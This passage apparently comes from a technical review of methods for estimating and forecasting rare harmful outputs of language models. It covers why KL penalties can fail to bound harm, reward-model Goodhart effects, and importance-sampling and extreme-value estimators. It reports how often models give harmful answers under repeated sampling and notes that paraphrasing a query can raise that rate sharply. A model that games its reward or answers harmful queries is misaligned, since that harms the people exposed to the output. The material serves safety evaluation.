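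Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and tested it on 200 problems. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did much better than the untrained model on the first attempt, but the untrained model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. Of all the methods tested, training with an α-divergence closer to forward than to reverse KL solved the most problems within 256 attempts. This supports the view that the choice of divergence matters in practice. However, the experiments don't separate the divergence's effect on the path of training from its effect on the final solution a network with limited capacity reaches, and the main GRPO run had no KL penalty.

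### How a small KL can allow a large harm

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model, but it doesn't always limit expected harm. Suppose the harm from a response exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference model, for every t ≥ 1, so the average harm is 2. A policy could shift a small probability ε to responses with harm above a given t and otherwise keep the reference model's proportions.

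| Harm threshold t | Reference probability above t | Policy's probability above t | KL(policy‖reference) | Policy's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.082 | 22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | about 2,000 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.0045 | about 200 million |

The KL shrinks from row to row while the expected harm grows without limit. KL(reference‖policy) is even smaller, at about 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, so reversing the direction doesn't help.

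The result depends on the heavy tail. If harm under the reference model followed an exponential distribution with the same mean of 2, no policy with a KL of 0.02 could raise expected harm above about 2.4. A limit on the ratio between the two models' probabilities would bound expected harm for either tail. If no response were more than ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, expected harm could rise at most tenfold.

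Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a related result about errors in the reward in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, but warned that future sources of reward could have heavier tails because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications.

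Ordinary testing would probably not reveal that the policy in the last row of the table produces harmful responses. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain no harmful ones 90% of the time.

### Estimating rare outputs of small models

Some researchers estimate the probability of a rare output directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used small transformers with one, two or four layers that always output the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the input. For each of eight input distributions, they chose 256 tokens that the model output with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, plain sampling would miss an output of probability 10⁻⁵ about half the time,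 and one of probability 10⁻⁹ almost always.

They compared two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. Its best version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each of the model's final internal activations into two parts and combines each first part with every second part. This turns n observed activations into n² artificial ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts are close to independent.

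Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability p by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\log\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because many estimates were zero, they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known probabilities of other tokens. Importance sampling then did best, followed by QLD. A simple Gaussian extrapolation was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

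Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer wouldn't have the known probabilities needed for this adjustment. Without it, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

$$\int_p^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{a}}\,dt$$

The exponent a sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. At a = 1.5, it penalizes the two about equally, apart from a weight for each token's rarity. At a = 2 with ε = 0, it is Wu and Hilton's loss. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, but it also determines how large the loss is for an estimate of zero. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at a = 2, an estimate of zero for a probability of 10⁻⁹ has a loss of about 3,000. If ε were a tenth as large, the loss would be about 30,000.

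They also introduce an estimator called GA-AMLS. It starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, creates new ones near them, and repeats. The product of the fractions kept at each stage estimates the token's probability, so nine stages that each keep 10% would give an estimate of 10⁻⁹.

At a = 1.5, GA-AMLS did better than all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well as QLD on the two-layer model. At a = 2, QLD did better, because it tends to overestimate and the loss penalizes underestimates more. GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more between tokens. Some of its estimates were far too low because its assumed activation distribution had the wrong tail.

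For the rarest tokens, even the reference values are uncertain. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ should occur about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency has a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling can't estimate an event's probability if it never finds an input that causes the event. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

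### Harmful answers to a single query

A model that samples its output can also give different answers to the same query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five models gave harmful answers to 313 harmful queries, using an automatic judge. The table shows the share of queries that got a harmful answer when the model always chose the most probable next token, and the share that got at least one among 10,000 sampled answers.

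| Model | One answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 answers per query by importance sampling from a modified model, called the proposal, that gives harmful answers more often. The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the original model can. They guarantee this by mixing in the original model's probabilities, which keeps KL(original‖proposal) finite. They also choose the proposal's settings by minimising an estimated forward KL from the ideal proposal, a mass-covering divergence that discourages the proposal from missing rare harmful answers.

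The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The comparison is least informative at that level because the researchers excluded queries whose 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴, this happens 37% of the time, and the reference estimates for the remaining queries average about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

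Errors by the judge could matter more. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, the estimate for a true probability of 0.0001 would be about 0.0011, and more samples would narrow the estimate around that wrong figure.

The estimate for one query is also a poor guide to the estimates for others. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the queries, without trying to make them more effective, the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, it rose from about 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015.

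Their experiments cover single answers from models that don't reason step by step before answering. They also give a formula for conversations with several turns, which multiplies the importance weights of all the turns. Multiplying the weights could make the estimates much noisier. If the squared weight averaged 2 in each turn and the turns were independent, the square of the product would average about a million after 20 turns.

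### Forecasting from the largest observed values

A deployed model may answer far more queries than its developers can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful output for each test query and extrapolate from the ten largest values. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the negative logarithm of the largest probability among n queries falls as a power of n.

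For example, suppose the largest probability is typically 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. Its negative logarithm falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by 0.75 again, so the forecast probability is about 0.006 for 10,000 queries and 0.02 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with questions about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for forecasts from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the test values. The tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal forecasts.

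They also report that 72% of the tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share within a factor of ten was 86%.

In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, they repeatedly sampled answers to each query and counted any that contained a key term. Their forecasts of whether the largest probability would exceed 0.5 were then correct 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to estimate such probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues later developed it. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of a set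 of 7,725 paraphrased queries to closely predict the worst cases in the other 70%. That test was fairly easy because a random split can put paraphrases of the same question in both groups.

Both groups assumed that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Like a Pareto tail fitted to returns, the forecasts can't account for a separate kind of query that isn't in the test set. If one query in 100,000 always produced a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries would have a 99% chance of including none of them, but about ten would appear in a deployment with a million queries.
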